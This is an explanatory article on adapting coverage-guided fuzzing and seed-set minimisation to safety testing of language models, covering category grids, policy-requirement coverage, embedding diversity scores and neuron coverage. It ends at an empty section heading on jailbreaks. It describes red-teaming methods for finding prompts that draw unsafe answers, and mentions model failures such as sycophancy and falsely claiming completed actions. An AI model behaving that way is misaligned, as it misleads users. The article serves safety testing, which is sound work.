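# Coverage-guided generation and seed-set minimisation for AI safety test prompts

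## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and what changes when the target is a language model

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on a very large number of machine-made inputs and checking for crashes. The name comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, where Barton Miller and his students fed random data to Unix utilities and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of those they tried. Most random data fails a program's first checks and never reaches the code behind them. Later tools addressed this with coverage-guided fuzzing, which records which parts of the code run on each input. If an input reaches a part that no earlier input reached, the tool keeps it and changes it further to make new inputs.

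Researchers now apply the same scheme to language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to find prompts that lead to unsafe behaviour. The program under test becomes the *target model*, which may be a bare model or an agent that uses tools. The overall method stays the same, but most of its components need replacing.

### The loop in American Fuzzy Lop

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, is the usual example. Zalewski, in *american fuzzy lop*, the tool's manual, gives the algorithm in six steps:

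1. Load the *seeds*, sample inputs that the user supplies, into a queue.
2. Take the next seed from the queue.
3. Trim it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged.
4. Change it in many different ways, and run the program on each result.
5. If a changed input makes the program take a branch that no earlier run took, add that input to the queue.
6. Go back to step 2.

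Inputs that crash the program or make it hang go into separate folders for a person to examine. The seeds that a run holds at any moment are its *seed set*, which the fuzzing literature calls the corpus. A *mutation* is any change that turns a seed into a new candidate. AFL's mutations are crude. It flips bits, adds small integers, overwrites bytes with values that often trigger bugs (such as zero or the largest possible integer), deletes blocks, and splices two files together, mostly without regard to what the file means.

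Step 5 is what guides the search. To carry it out, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point when it compiles the program. *Technical Details*, from the documentation of AFL's community-maintained successor AFL++, explains that these instructions record pairs, each made up of the block of code that execution came from and the block it went to. Suppose one input takes the program through blocks A, B, C, D, E. That gives the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE. A second input follows A, B, C, A, E, which adds CA and AE, so AFL keeps it. A third loops through A, B, C three times before going on to D and E. Its overall path is new, but every pair in it has occurred before, so AFL would discard it if it looked only at which pairs occurred. AFL also counts how often each pair occurs, in coarse bands (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), and treats a new band as new behaviour. It keeps the third input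 because that input takes AB three times where earlier inputs took it once. Running a loop 48 times instead of 47 would not count as new behaviour, because both counts fall in the same band.

AFL works with such small local facts because, if it compared whole paths, a great many inputs would count as new and the queue would grow out of control.

Coverage guidance greatly increased the number of branch pairs reached in a trial described in the AFL++ documentation. The target was GNU patch, a utility that applies edits to files, and the starting input was a dummy text file that exercised 163 branch pairs. Blind mutation reached 265 pairs. With a comparable number of executions, mutation guided by branch pairs reached 2,070, and the full AFL scheme with its count bands reached 2,597. In a second trial, which started from a valid patch file, only the full scheme found a crash, and it found just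 one. Because these are single sessions from the tool's own documentation, they are stronger evidence that guidance helps than that AFL's particular design choices are right. *Registered Report*, a dissection of AFL by Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues, remarks that many of those choices remained untested even though other researchers routinely build on the tool as it stands.

Zalewski has two rules for choosing seeds: keep the files small, ideally under a kilobyte, and use several only if they make the program do different things. Fifty holiday photos, for example, are no better than one for testing an image library. *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing* (Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues, 2019) explains why. A fuzzer works through mutations of every seed it holds, so thousands of near-duplicates make it repeat the same exploration thousands of times. A single empty file is also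 a poor starting point, because the fuzzer then has to discover the whole input format by accident. The goal is a small set of short seeds that reaches as much of the program as the full collection does. Finding the smallest such set is a set-cover problem, which AFL's afl-cmin tool solves approximately.

### The same loop around a language model

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) was an early application of coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. It kept a mutated input when the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce) were more than a set distance from those of every earlier input. In one 24-hour run on a small character-level language model, it got the model to generate six of ten forbidden words, while random search got one.

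Odena and Goodfellow needed a new coverage measure because a network's input hardly affects which lines of its code run. They point out that the code is mostly matrix multiplication, and that most of its many branches depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the architecture fixes, and very little on the values in them. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) had already measured this effect on fifteen networks, including image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors. Ten randomly picked inputs executed every line of the Python code for all fifteen, and a single input was enough for most of them.

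None of those were language models, but the argument applies to language models too. A standard forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), runs much the same code for a request for a soup recipe as for a request for help with a burglary. The length of the prompt and the point at which the answer stops change the execution path somewhat, but those changes reveal little about safety. In an agent, the ordinary software that calls the tools does branch, but the model inside it still doesn't in any useful sense. If a tester attaches AFL to such a model, step 5 stops adding prompts to the queue after the first few seeds, because every mutated prompt looks redundant. The run then becomes blind mutation of the starting prompts.

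This assumes that inputs which run the same code behave alike, which is usually a good enough assumption for testing ordinary software. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) lists adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to make a network err, among the reasons such assumptions fail for neural networks.

Something other than a branch must therefore serve as the *coverage unit*, the thing that a test can reach or miss. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, whose own results with neuron-based units on language models were weak where finding errors was concerned, give a definition general enough to reuse. Choose a set of units *U* and a rule φ that scores each unit *u* for a set of tests *T*. Then

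coverage(*T*) = (1/|*U*|) · Σ φ(*u*, *T*), summed over all *u* in *U*.

In the simplest case, φ is 1 if some test reaches the unit and 0 if none does, and *coverage* is the share of units reached. The units could be neurons, but they could equally be topics, written requirements or types of answer.

Choosing coverage units of the right size is difficult. Lines of code are too coarse because every input reaches the same ones. Exact activations are too fine, and Odena and Goodfellow note that most inputs would count as new coverage if every new activation vector did. Exact text is also too fine, because a sampled answer of several hundred words will almost never occur twice. The units are also less objective than in ordinary fuzzing. AFL gets its branches from the compiler, but for a language model someone has to write a list of topics or behaviours, so 100 percent coverage means that the tests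 reached everything on that list.

#### Failures without crashes

The operating system reports crashes to AFL, so AFL needs no separate check for them. A language model that gives dangerous advice still exits normally and produces grammatical text. Software testers face a milder form of this problem with silent errors. Zalewski suggests catching these by editing the program so that it aborts when, say, two arithmetic libraries disagree about the same calculation, and the forbidden-word list in TensorFuzz is a similar mechanical check. But deciding whether an answer flatters a mistaken user or gives real help with a crime requires interpretation. Prompt testing therefore needs a *judge* (an "oracle" in software testing), which may be a classifier, another language model or a person. Judges make errors, and these can accumulate over a long search.

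AFL's branch record also helps distinguish crashes from one another. AFL++ counts a crash as distinct if its trace contains a branch pair absent from all earlier crashes, or lacks a pair that all of them shared. A language model produces no informative trace to compare, so a tester with forty failing prompts has no ready way to tell how many different weaknesses they expose.

#### Results that change from run to run

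AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes a stability score, which measures how consistently a program behaves on identical input. Most programs score 100 percent. When the score drops far enough, AFL++ can no longer distinguish the real effects of a changed input from phantom ones. Language models are normally this unstable because they usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution. Turning off the randomness doesn't entirely fix the problem, because large sums on graphics processors can come out differently from one run to the next, as Odena and Goodfellow mention. Their admittedly naive remedy was to store an input twice if it gave different coverage the second time.

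A prompt that produces a failure in one run out of ten will pass a single test 90 percent of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have a 90 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). Single tests can also lead a search to keep prompts that rarely fail. If 1,000 candidates each fail one time in a hundred and the search tests each of them once, it will keep about ten, nearly all of which will pass a second test.

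#### The price of a test

The AFL++ documentation recommends a speed above 500 runs a second, or under two milliseconds each, and warns that a job running below 100 a second will probably take a very long time. Fuzzers need this speed because almost every run finds nothing new. On the documentation's sample status screen, the main random-mutation stage has made 20 million runs and found 1,903 new paths, about one for every 10,500 runs.

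If a model's answer and the judge's verdict take five seconds together, a tester who sends prompts one at a time would wait more than fourteen hours for each new find at AFL's yield. The repeat runs that sampling requires would add to that. Sending prompts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total cost. It is therefore worth spending far more effort per test than AFL does on choosing which seed to change and how to change it. Redundant seeds also waste more time than they do in AFL, since each of fifty paraphrases of one question takes several seconds to test.

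#### Mutations that keep their meaning

Zalewski acknowledges that AFL's default mutations suit compact formats such as images but work less well on wordy ones such as HTML or SQL, and English is wordier still. Odena and Goodfellow mutated text by deleting, inserting or replacing one random character at a time. One such edit to a request for a modern chatbot introduces a typo without changing the question, and a few hundred turn the request into gibberish that few users would send.

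A useful mutation changes something a reader would notice, such as the setting, the speaker's purpose or the language, and usually another language model has to write it. People already use language models to fuzz ordinary software, and *Large Language Models Based Fuzzing Techniques* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys that work. One tool it covers, ChatFuzz, keeps the standard loop and adds a step in which ChatGPT writes variants of a chosen seed. To limit cost, two others, Fuzz4All and WhiteFox, use GPT-4 only for analysis and a smaller model for the bulk generation. A model that rewrites a prompt can also drift away from the behaviour the tester meant to probe, a risk that flipping bits does not carry.

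The counterparts line up as follows.

| Part of a fuzzer | In AFL | In prompt testing |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A small valid file | A prompt or scenario |
| Mutation | Bit flips, deletions, splices | Rewording or a change of scenario, usually by a language model |
| Test run | One execution, ideally under 2 ms | One or more sampled answers, or a whole conversation |
| Feedback (decides what to keep and try next) | New branch pairs or count bands | New categories, meanings or activations, or the judge's score |
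| Oracle | Fatal signal or time-out | Judge |
| Seed-set minimisation | afl-cmin: fewer files, same branch coverage | Fewer prompts, same coverage of the chosen units |
| Shortening one failing input | afl-tmin: a simpler file that still crashes | Prompt reduction: a shorter prompt that still fails |

### Input, response and failure coverage

Without branches to count, testers can measure coverage of the prompts, the model's responses or its failures, and a test set can score high on one and low on another. Suppose a harmless test checks whether the model agrees with a user who states something false, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A tester might vary the subject (geography, arithmetic, history, spelling) and the user's manner (tentative, confident, claiming expertise), which makes twelve combinations. *Input coverage* is the share of the twelve that the prompts include.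 *Response coverage* is based on the kinds of response the model might give: correcting the user plainly, correcting them with heavy hedging, avoiding the point, or agreeing. *Failure coverage* is the share of the twelve combinations in which the judge has found the model agreeing.

Twelve prompts, one for each combination, give full input coverage. If the model plainly corrects the user every time, response coverage is one in four and failure coverage is zero. A second set of twelve different prompts, all about geography and all from a confident user, has input coverage of only one in twelve, but it might draw out all four kinds of response and one failing combination. The second set would then be the only one to find a failure, despite its much lower input coverage.

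Failure coverage is also the hardest of these numbers to interpret. Input coverage has a known maximum because the tester defined the grid, but nobody knows beforehand how many of the twelve combinations the model can fail in. A failure coverage of zero is therefore equally consistent with a sound model and a weak set of prompts.

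## Coverage of labelled behaviours, requirements and meanings

A tester who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers can use three kinds of coverage unit: labelled categories of behaviour, the requirements in a written policy, and groups of texts with similar meanings. None of these requires the target model's weights, which many companies keep private.

### Category grids

The easiest unit to work with is a cell in a table. The tester lists the behaviours to look for and the situations to look for them in, and each combination makes one cell. Then

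category coverage = cells reached / all cells.

Suppose the behaviours are sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), inventing sources, disclosing private data, and falsely claiming to have completed an action. The contexts are homework help, customer service, and office work with email and files. The tester writes five prompts for each of the twelve behaviour-context cells, and a judge counts the failures in each cell.

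| Failures out of five | Homework help | Customer service | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented sources | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure of private data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False claims of completed actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every cell contains prompts, so input coverage is 12/12, or 100 percent. The model fails in three cells, so failure coverage is 3/12, or 25 percent. The nine zeros are weak evidence of safety, because five prompts can easily miss a failure that occurs one time in ten. More prompts in those cells could raise failure coverage, but input coverage has nothing left to gain, and a search that kept only prompts that reached a new cell would have stopped at twelve. (Archive methods get round this by replacing a cell's prompt when they find a better one.)

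*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger grid to test for harmful answers. The grid had 420 cells, one for each combination of 14 safety categories, 6 writing styles such as slang and role play, and 5 persuasion techniques such as citing an expert. A language model wrote three prompts for each cell, 1,260 in all. The comparison set was 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset, 90 from each safety category. On five of the seven target models, at least two of the tool's three versions produced more than twice as many failures as the comparison set. On the other two models, the best version produced 22 and 31 percent more.

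This can't be attributed to the grid alone. In every version, the generator could also draw on 20 prompts per category that had already caused unsafe answers in GPT-3.5, while the comparison set was produced without such prompts.

Coverage also depends on how finely the tester divides the subject. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) sorts 23,446 prompts into 7 broad dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. Seven well-chosen prompts would cover all the dimensions but less than 3 percent of the subcategories. The list of categories is also somewhat arbitrary. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to enumerate the categories, they got different answers on each attempt, so they merged the lists of earlier benchmarks instead. The merged list has overlaps. Defamation, for example, appears under one dimension for individuals and another for organisations such as companies.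 A category with many prompts can also barely cover a topic within it. Ugarte and colleagues found that only one of the 839 drug-related entries in a safety dataset mentioned fentanyl.

Anyone who can query the model can use a grid. Language models can do the sorting, so most of the human effort goes into agreeing on the categories. Zhu and colleagues needed 5.4 hours on eight GPUs for a pool that began with about two million texts.

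The coverage figure is easy to inflate, though. One weak prompt per cell is enough to fill the grid, and a prompt counts even if the tester assigns it to the wrong cell. The ASTRAL algorithm runs each prompt as soon as the generator has written it, without checking that it has the requested category and style. A tester can also raise the percentage without adding any tests by merging hard-to-fill cells with their neighbours.

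#### Pairwise coverage

Each added feature multiplies the size of a grid. If the tester above also varies the user's manner (tentative, confident or claiming expertise) and the language (English or Spanish), the twelve cells become 72. Software testers deal with this through pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different features to occur together in at least one test. The enlarged grid has 53 such pairs, and twelve prompts can cover them all:

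| | Homework help | Customer service | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Tentative, Spanish | Confident, English | Expert, English |
| Invented sources | Confident, English | Expert, Spanish | Tentative, English |
| Disclosure of private data | Expert, English | Tentative, English | Confident, Spanish |
| False claims of completed actions | Tentative, Spanish | Confident, English | Expert, English |

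Each behaviour and each context occurs with all three manners and both languages. But most combinations of three values are missing. The only prompt about sycophancy in office work comes from a self-declared expert, so a model that flatters only tentative users in office work would pass. Three-way coverage would include that case, but it would take at least 36 prompts.

Ugarte and colleagues offer pairwise and three-way selection for grids too large to fill, although they filled all 420 cells in their own experiment. Pairwise coverage would have needed only 84 prompts. The saving grows with the grid. Adding eight languages as a fourth feature would increase the full grid to 3,360 cells but the pairwise set to only 112 prompts. The saving is worthwhile only if most failures depend on one or two features at a time, which is doubtful for a model that fails only when a particular subject, tone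 and cover story are combined.

### Requirement coverage

A grid contains only what the tester thought of. A developer's published policy is a list that the tester didn't write and that the developer has undertaken to follow. To measure requirement coverage, the tester splits the policy into separate requirements and calculates the share with at least one relevant test.

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) did this in *SpecEval* for documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe how their models should behave. They divided the documents into 46, 49 and 23 statements respectively and had GPT-4.1 write the tests. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turned them into prompts over several rounds, using a judge's ratings as feedback. The final set has 2,360 prompts, 20 per statement. Coverage is 100 percent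 by construction, because prompts were written for every statement.

A test can cover a requirement and still measure the wrong thing. One OpenAI statement requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR would have prevented the harm. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) handles unclear rules better because its judging instructions allow a third verdict, "ambiguous", for cases that the specification doesn't settle.

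Coverage is much lower when the tester starts from existing prompts. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) extracted 56 safety claims about self-harm, violence and bias from the system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models) of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test only 29 of the claims. Most of the rest concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat. The team then compared the 29 with 97 prompts on the same three subjects from SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests. They found a relevant prompt for 17, or 59 percent of the testable claims and 30 percent of the total. A count by subject would have given 100 percent, because the prompts covered all three subjects.

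A prompt on the same subject as a claim is relevant only if it can produce evidence for or against the claim. One claim in the system cards is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that complies with such an attempt is behaving as described. Checking for refusal was the right test for only 9 of the 17 covered claims. Both models refused more than 95 percent of the original prompts, but after rewording the prompts, Moshood and colleagues confirmed answers that contradicted six of those nine claims, even though all six already counted as covered.

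People can also disagree about which prompts are relevant. One claim from a question-and-answer bias benchmark ended by stating that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues treated a list of ethnic slurs as evidence against this claim, based on the wording of that last clause, but a stricter reader could reply that the claim was only about the benchmark.

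Engineers of safety-critical software avoid some of this by recording which requirement each test covers when they write it. *Requirements Coverage-Guided Minimization for Natural Language Test Cases* (Pan, Niu et al., 2025) uses automotive data in which 736 plain-language tests each cover one of 54 requirements. One test per requirement would give full coverage, so the other 682 do not increase coverage, even if they find other faults.

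#### Matching tests to requirements with a language model

Checking relevance by hand is slow, because even 29 claims and 97 prompts make 2,813 possible pairs. Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic method in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*. They designed it for programs that a language model writes from a prompt, so their requirements are software requirements and each test consists of an input and the expected output.

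The method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Its *surprise* at a test *T*, given a set of requirements *R*, is the average negative log-probability of the test's *n* tokens:

H(*T* | *R*) = −(1/*n*) · Σ log P(*tᵢ* | earlier tokens, *R*).

Tambon and colleagues count a test as covering a requirement if stressing that requirement lowers the surprise. They stress it by spotlighting, a technique that adjusts attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the processing of the current one. If the words of the requirement receive less than a set share of the attention (10 percent in these experiments), spotlighting scales their weights up towards that share.

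The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Split the prompt into requirements with a rule-based parser.
2. Take a test and compute its surprise given the whole prompt.
3. For each requirement not yet covered, spotlight it and compute the surprise again.
4. Mark the requirement as covered if the new value minus the old one is below a threshold τ, which is zero or negative.
5. Repeat for the remaining tests, then divide the number of covered requirements by the total.

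One of their examples is a function that takes two whole numbers, *n* and *m*. It must average all the integers from *n* to *m*, round the result and convert it to binary, and return −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. Two tests use ordinary inputs, 1 to 5 and 7 to 13, and the method links both to the averaging and rounding requirements. It links the requirement to return −1 only to a test with inputs 7 and 5. If the program lacks any check for *n* being greater than *m*, either ordinary test executes every line of it. The test with 7 and 5 is then redundant by code coverage, although it is the only one that exposes the fault.

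Surprise averaged over a long test proved unreliable. Tambon and colleagues therefore ask the model whether the test follows from the requirements and measure the surprise of a single token meaning yes. For example, if spotlighting raised the probability of that token from 0.60 to 0.75, surprise would fall from 0.51 to 0.29. Because spotlighting also causes small, meaningless changes, they tuned τ on a few training examples.

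The experiments used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ (164 problems) and LiveCodeBench (112), and two open models for scoring. Test sets with higher prompt coverage found more faults, even among sets of equal size. For sets of three tests, going from zero to full coverage raised the chance of finding a fault by 39 or 15 percentage points on HumanEval+, depending on the scoring model, and by 7 or 9 points on LiveCodeBench. The benefit shrank as the test sets grew.

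Another experiment used coverage to guide the writing of new tests. The researchers collected programs whose faults the existing tests had missed and asked GPT-4.1-nano to write more tests. They gave the model either the program with its unexecuted lines marked or the prompt with its uncovered requirements marked.

| Faults detected | Guided by code coverage | Guided by prompt coverage |
|---|---|---|
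| HumanEval+ (88 faulty programs) | 16 (18%) | 43 (49%) |
| LiveCodeBench (68 faulty programs) | 16 (24%) | 39 (57%) |

Part of this large difference comes from the generator's input, because it worked from faulty code in one condition and from the requirements in the other. On HumanEval+, the code-guided tests made 54 of the faulty programs behave differently from a correct one, but detected only 16 of the faults. That gap would arise if the generator often copied its expected outputs from the faulty code. A comparison with a generator that saw the requirements without coverage marks would show how much the marks contribute.

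Tambon and colleagues leave uses beyond code generation to future work. Carrying the method over to a safety policy would assume several things that they haven't tested:

- The policy splits into sentences that make sense alone. Many safety rules have exceptions or give way to other rules.
- Each test includes the expected behaviour. A software test states the right output, but a safety prompt doesn't, so somebody would have to write down what an acceptable answer looks like.
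- Lower surprise means that the test puts the requirement at stake. A prompt might only mention privacy and still look closely related to a privacy rule.
- A threshold tuned on code works for policies. It would be safer to tune it again on pairs of prompts and rules that people have labelled.

Prompt coverage tracked code coverage less closely on LiveCodeBench, which is some reason for caution. Tambon and colleagues attribute the weaker match partly to problems that embed their requirements in a story, as test scenarios for chatbots and agents often do.

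The scoring model must have open weights, because the method changes its attention, but the target model can be closed. With 1,000 tests and 50 requirements, the method needs at most 51,000 single-token predictions, and fewer in practice because it skips requirements that are already covered. As with a grid, a tester could inflate the coverage figure by writing one easy test per requirement. They could also raise it by repeating a rule's wording in the test, or by moving τ closer to zero.

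### Semantic coverage and diversity scores

Semantic coverage doesn't need a list of categories or rules. An *embedding model* turns each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The tester embeds a large pool of prompts and has a clustering algorithm divide them into *k* groups. Each test prompt then goes to the nearest group, and

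semantic coverage = clusters that contain at least one test / *k*.

The pool has to extend beyond the test set, because if the tester clusters only the tests, every cluster contains a test and coverage is 100 percent whatever the prompts are. Embedding the model's answers instead of the prompts gives a form of response coverage, where fifty prompts that all draw the same polite refusal might reach only one cluster. *RACC* (2026) instead uses safety-related concepts drawn from the target model's internal representations, so the tester needs access to them.

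The number of clusters strongly affects the coverage score. Forty prompts might reach nine clusters out of ten, which is 90 percent coverage. If the tester divides the same pool into 200 clusters, those forty prompts can cover at most 20 percent. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) similarly objects that any method that counts filled bins requires somebody to choose the bin size.

Setting a similarity threshold instead of a number of clusters has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues count two prompts as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.75. The AI agent that did the deduplication normally chose 0.9, but they found that this left too many near-copies. At 0.75, deduplication cut the final benchmark from 46,534 prompts to 23,446.

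Friedman and Dieng propose a diversity score that needs neither bins nor a reference pool. The tester fills a table *K* with the similarity of every pair of texts, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. With λ₁ to λₙ as the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, where *n* is the number of texts,

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The eigenvalues sum to one, and each is the share of the set's variety that lies along one independent direction. The score is an effective number of different texts, equal to *n* if all the texts are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all the same. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the score is 1.75. At a similarity of 0.9, the score falls to 1.22.

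The score depends on how the tester defines similarity. For example, two questions, each written in English and in Spanish, make four prompts. These prompts score 2 if similarity depends only on the question, and 2.83 if it depends equally on the question and the language. The translations add no new questions, but they are useful if the tester wants to know whether the model behaves differently in Spanish.

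Unlike a coverage figure, a diversity score can also fall when the tester adds tests. Suppose a set has ten interchangeable prompts about sycophancy and ten about privacy, and the two groups are completely dissimilar. The set's Vendi score is 2. Adding eighty more prompts about sycophancy lowers the score to 1.38 because 90% of the prompts are now about sycophancy, although the set still covers everything it covered before.

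*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties that diversity scores combine: how many categories a set contains (variety), how evenly it spreads over them (balance), and how far apart they are (disparity). Su and colleagues built sequences of five datasets in which only one of these properties changed, then checked whether 21 diversity measures ranked the datasets correctly. None of the measures responded to one property alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. The average distance between pairs, a popular measure, did worse, and Su and colleagues advise against it.

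For variety, the property closest to coverage, the paper recommends two other measures, one of which is the total length of the shortest network connecting all the texts. It tested each measure at a single setting, using only simulated vectors and sentences from English Wikipedia, so the ranking may not carry over to long prompts or whole conversations.

They also found that the choice of embedding model matters. With a model built to represent writing style, the measures couldn't detect differences in meaning. Results also varied among models built for meaning. Average pairwise distance measured both variety and balance poorly with one model, both reasonably well with another, and only balance well with a third. A tester can check a model beforehand by embedding prompts with known differences, such as paraphrases of one request and requests for different things, and seeing whether the distances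 match those differences.

These measures suit testers who have many unlabelled prompts and some computing power. Zhu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their pool in about five hours on two graphics processors, but they judged it impractical to cluster nearly two million texts at once. Computing the Vendi score of *n* prompts from a table of similarities takes time proportional to *n*³. If similarity is the dot product of two embeddings of length *d*, the time is proportional to *d*²*n*, which makes sets of tens of thousands of prompts manageable.

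The easiest way to inflate all of these measures is to add irrelevant variety. Cookery questions, random strings and odd formatting can lie far from the existing prompts, and so raise the diversity of a privacy test without testing anything about privacy. When the measure uses embeddings of the model's answers, a tester can get a similar effect by sampling the same prompt many times at a high randomness setting, since some of the answers will probably fall in new clusters. Friedman and Dieng recommend using their score alongside a separate measure of quality. For test prompts, that measure would have to include whether each prompt still tests the behaviour in question.

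## Coverage of a model's internal activations

A tester who can read the target model's activations can take coverage units from them instead of from a list of topics or a separate embedding model. Two requests that look different may produce almost the same activations, in which case the second may add little to the test. Every measure in this section requires access to the activations, so only the developers of a closed model can use these measures on it.

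### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore*, the 2017 work that showed how few inputs it takes to run every line of a network's code, Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, the network's internal units, instead of lines. With *N* as the set of neurons and *t* as a threshold that the tester chooses,

neuron coverage(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : activation of *n* > *t* on at least one test in *T*}| / |*N*|.

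A neuron that no test has activated is analogous to a line of code that no test has run. The analogy is loose because a neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations, and activating it once doesn't exercise all of them.

Later criteria record more than whether a neuron was on:

- *Multisection coverage* divides each neuron's range on the training data into bands and counts the bands that the tests reach.
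- *Boundary coverage* counts the upper and lower limits of that range that the tests exceed. *Strong activation coverage* counts only the upper limits.
- *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that rank among the *k* most active in their layer on at least one test. A related measure counts the different top-*k* combinations.
- *Layer-wise coverage* adds up how strongly the neurons in each layer vary together across the tests. It has no fixed maximum, so it isn't a share.
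- *Causality-aware coverage* estimates which connections between neurons in neighbouring layers carry an effect, and calculates the share that the tests reveal.

An early criticism was *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which modified existing attack algorithms so that they also increased neuron coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural and produced a more skewed mix of predictions. Like most work on neuron coverage at the time, the paper studied image networks, so it left open whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for language models.

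### Errors, noise and diversity

Ren and colleagues studied the same question in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They tested seven criteria in eleven settings, including simple neuron coverage at three thresholds and all the refinements above except the top-*k* measures. The six models ranged from ALBERT, with 12 million parameters, to a LLaMA model with 7 billion. The tasks were sorting news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and translating and summarising text. None of the tasks concerned safety, so an error meant a wrong label or a poorer translation or summary.

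A transformer processes a text token by token, so each neuron has one activation per token. Ren and colleagues averaged these across each input. Averaging makes the measure stable but can hide a brief response. A neuron that reaches 5.0 on one token out of fifty and stays at zero on the rest averages 0.1, which is below the lowest threshold they used.

Their main experiment tested whether inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than other new inputs do. For each classification task, they took 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly and made two sets of altered versions. The first set left the model's answer unchanged, and the second, produced with standard attack algorithms, made it wrong. For example, when the model judged whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did. If coverage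 detects errors, the second set should raise it clearly more than the first.

Error-causing alterations raised coverage only slightly more than harmless ones did. In decoder-only models, the type that includes chatbots, strong activation coverage rose by 22.6 percentage points with error-causing alterations and by 21.8 with harmless ones. Across all settings, the study's headline figure for the difference is 0.32 percent, though its running text gives 0.28. Repeated subsampling suggested that many of the differences were real, but differences this small are of little use for finding failures.

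An average over such different criteria may obscure the results for causality-aware coverage, whose values are very small. In decoder-only models, it started at about 0.017, and noise raised it by 0.001 and errors by 0.006. Errors also raised it more than noise did in the other two architectures, though in one of them the increases were close, at 0.006 and 0.005. If any of the seven criteria deserves a closer look for finding errors, it is probably this one.

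Coverage tracked diversity much better. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with two sets of near-copies, each made by slightly altering a small subset of the originals. One set also had 5,000 texts, and the other was larger. A good measure should score the original texts highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. Coverage produced this ranking in 26 of 33 combinations of model and setting on classification tasks, and in 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. For BERT, strong activation coverage was 50 percent for the original texts, 43 percent for the larger set of near-copies and 32 percent for the smaller one. Most of the exceptions came from layer-wise coverage, or from low thresholds at which coverage was already close to its maximum. At a threshold of 0.25, the original 5,000 texts activated every neuron in BERT, so no further test could raise the score.

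The criteria also responded to the balance of categories. Doubling 2,500 texts from one category to 5,000 raised BERT's neuron coverage from 59 to 67.5 percent at the strictest threshold, while adding 2,500 texts from a second category raised it to 83 percent. This expected order held in 30 of 33 cases. However, the differences between these sets of texts are large, and a tester could probably detect them more easily by embedding the texts.

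#### Coverage as a guide for generating tests

Ren and colleagues also used three of the criteria to guide a fuzzing loop. The loop started from 1,000 texts and created variants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. It kept a variant as a new seed if it raised coverage. Each run produced 10,000 variants.

| Guidance | Variants that the model misclassified |
|---|---|
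| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the failure rate from 15.89 to 20.45 percent. The paper's abstract correctly reports this gain as 4.56 percentage points, but its introduction gives 3.35 percent, which matches none of the results. The guided search found 29 percent more failures, a larger increase than expected given the near-zero result for errors and noise. Ren and colleagues suggest that a weak signal accumulates over many rounds of selection.

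The result may be due to accumulated edits rather than coverage. As described, random mutation always started from the original texts, while the guided search also mutated variants it had already changed. A text with several edits is more likely to confuse a classifier, whatever its coverage. A fairer baseline would also keep variants for further mutation, choosing them at random but keeping them at the same rate as the guided search.

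Coverage guidance also adds computing time. At its own success rate, random mutation would need about 12,900 variants to find the same 2,045 failures, so guidance is worthwhile only if it takes less time than generating and running another 2,900 variants. Ren and colleagues report about 265 seconds for the combined guidance on classification and 7,700 seconds on translation and summarisation, but they give no time for random mutation, so their figures are not enough to tell whether guidance saves time.

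#### Jailbreaks and unusual prompts

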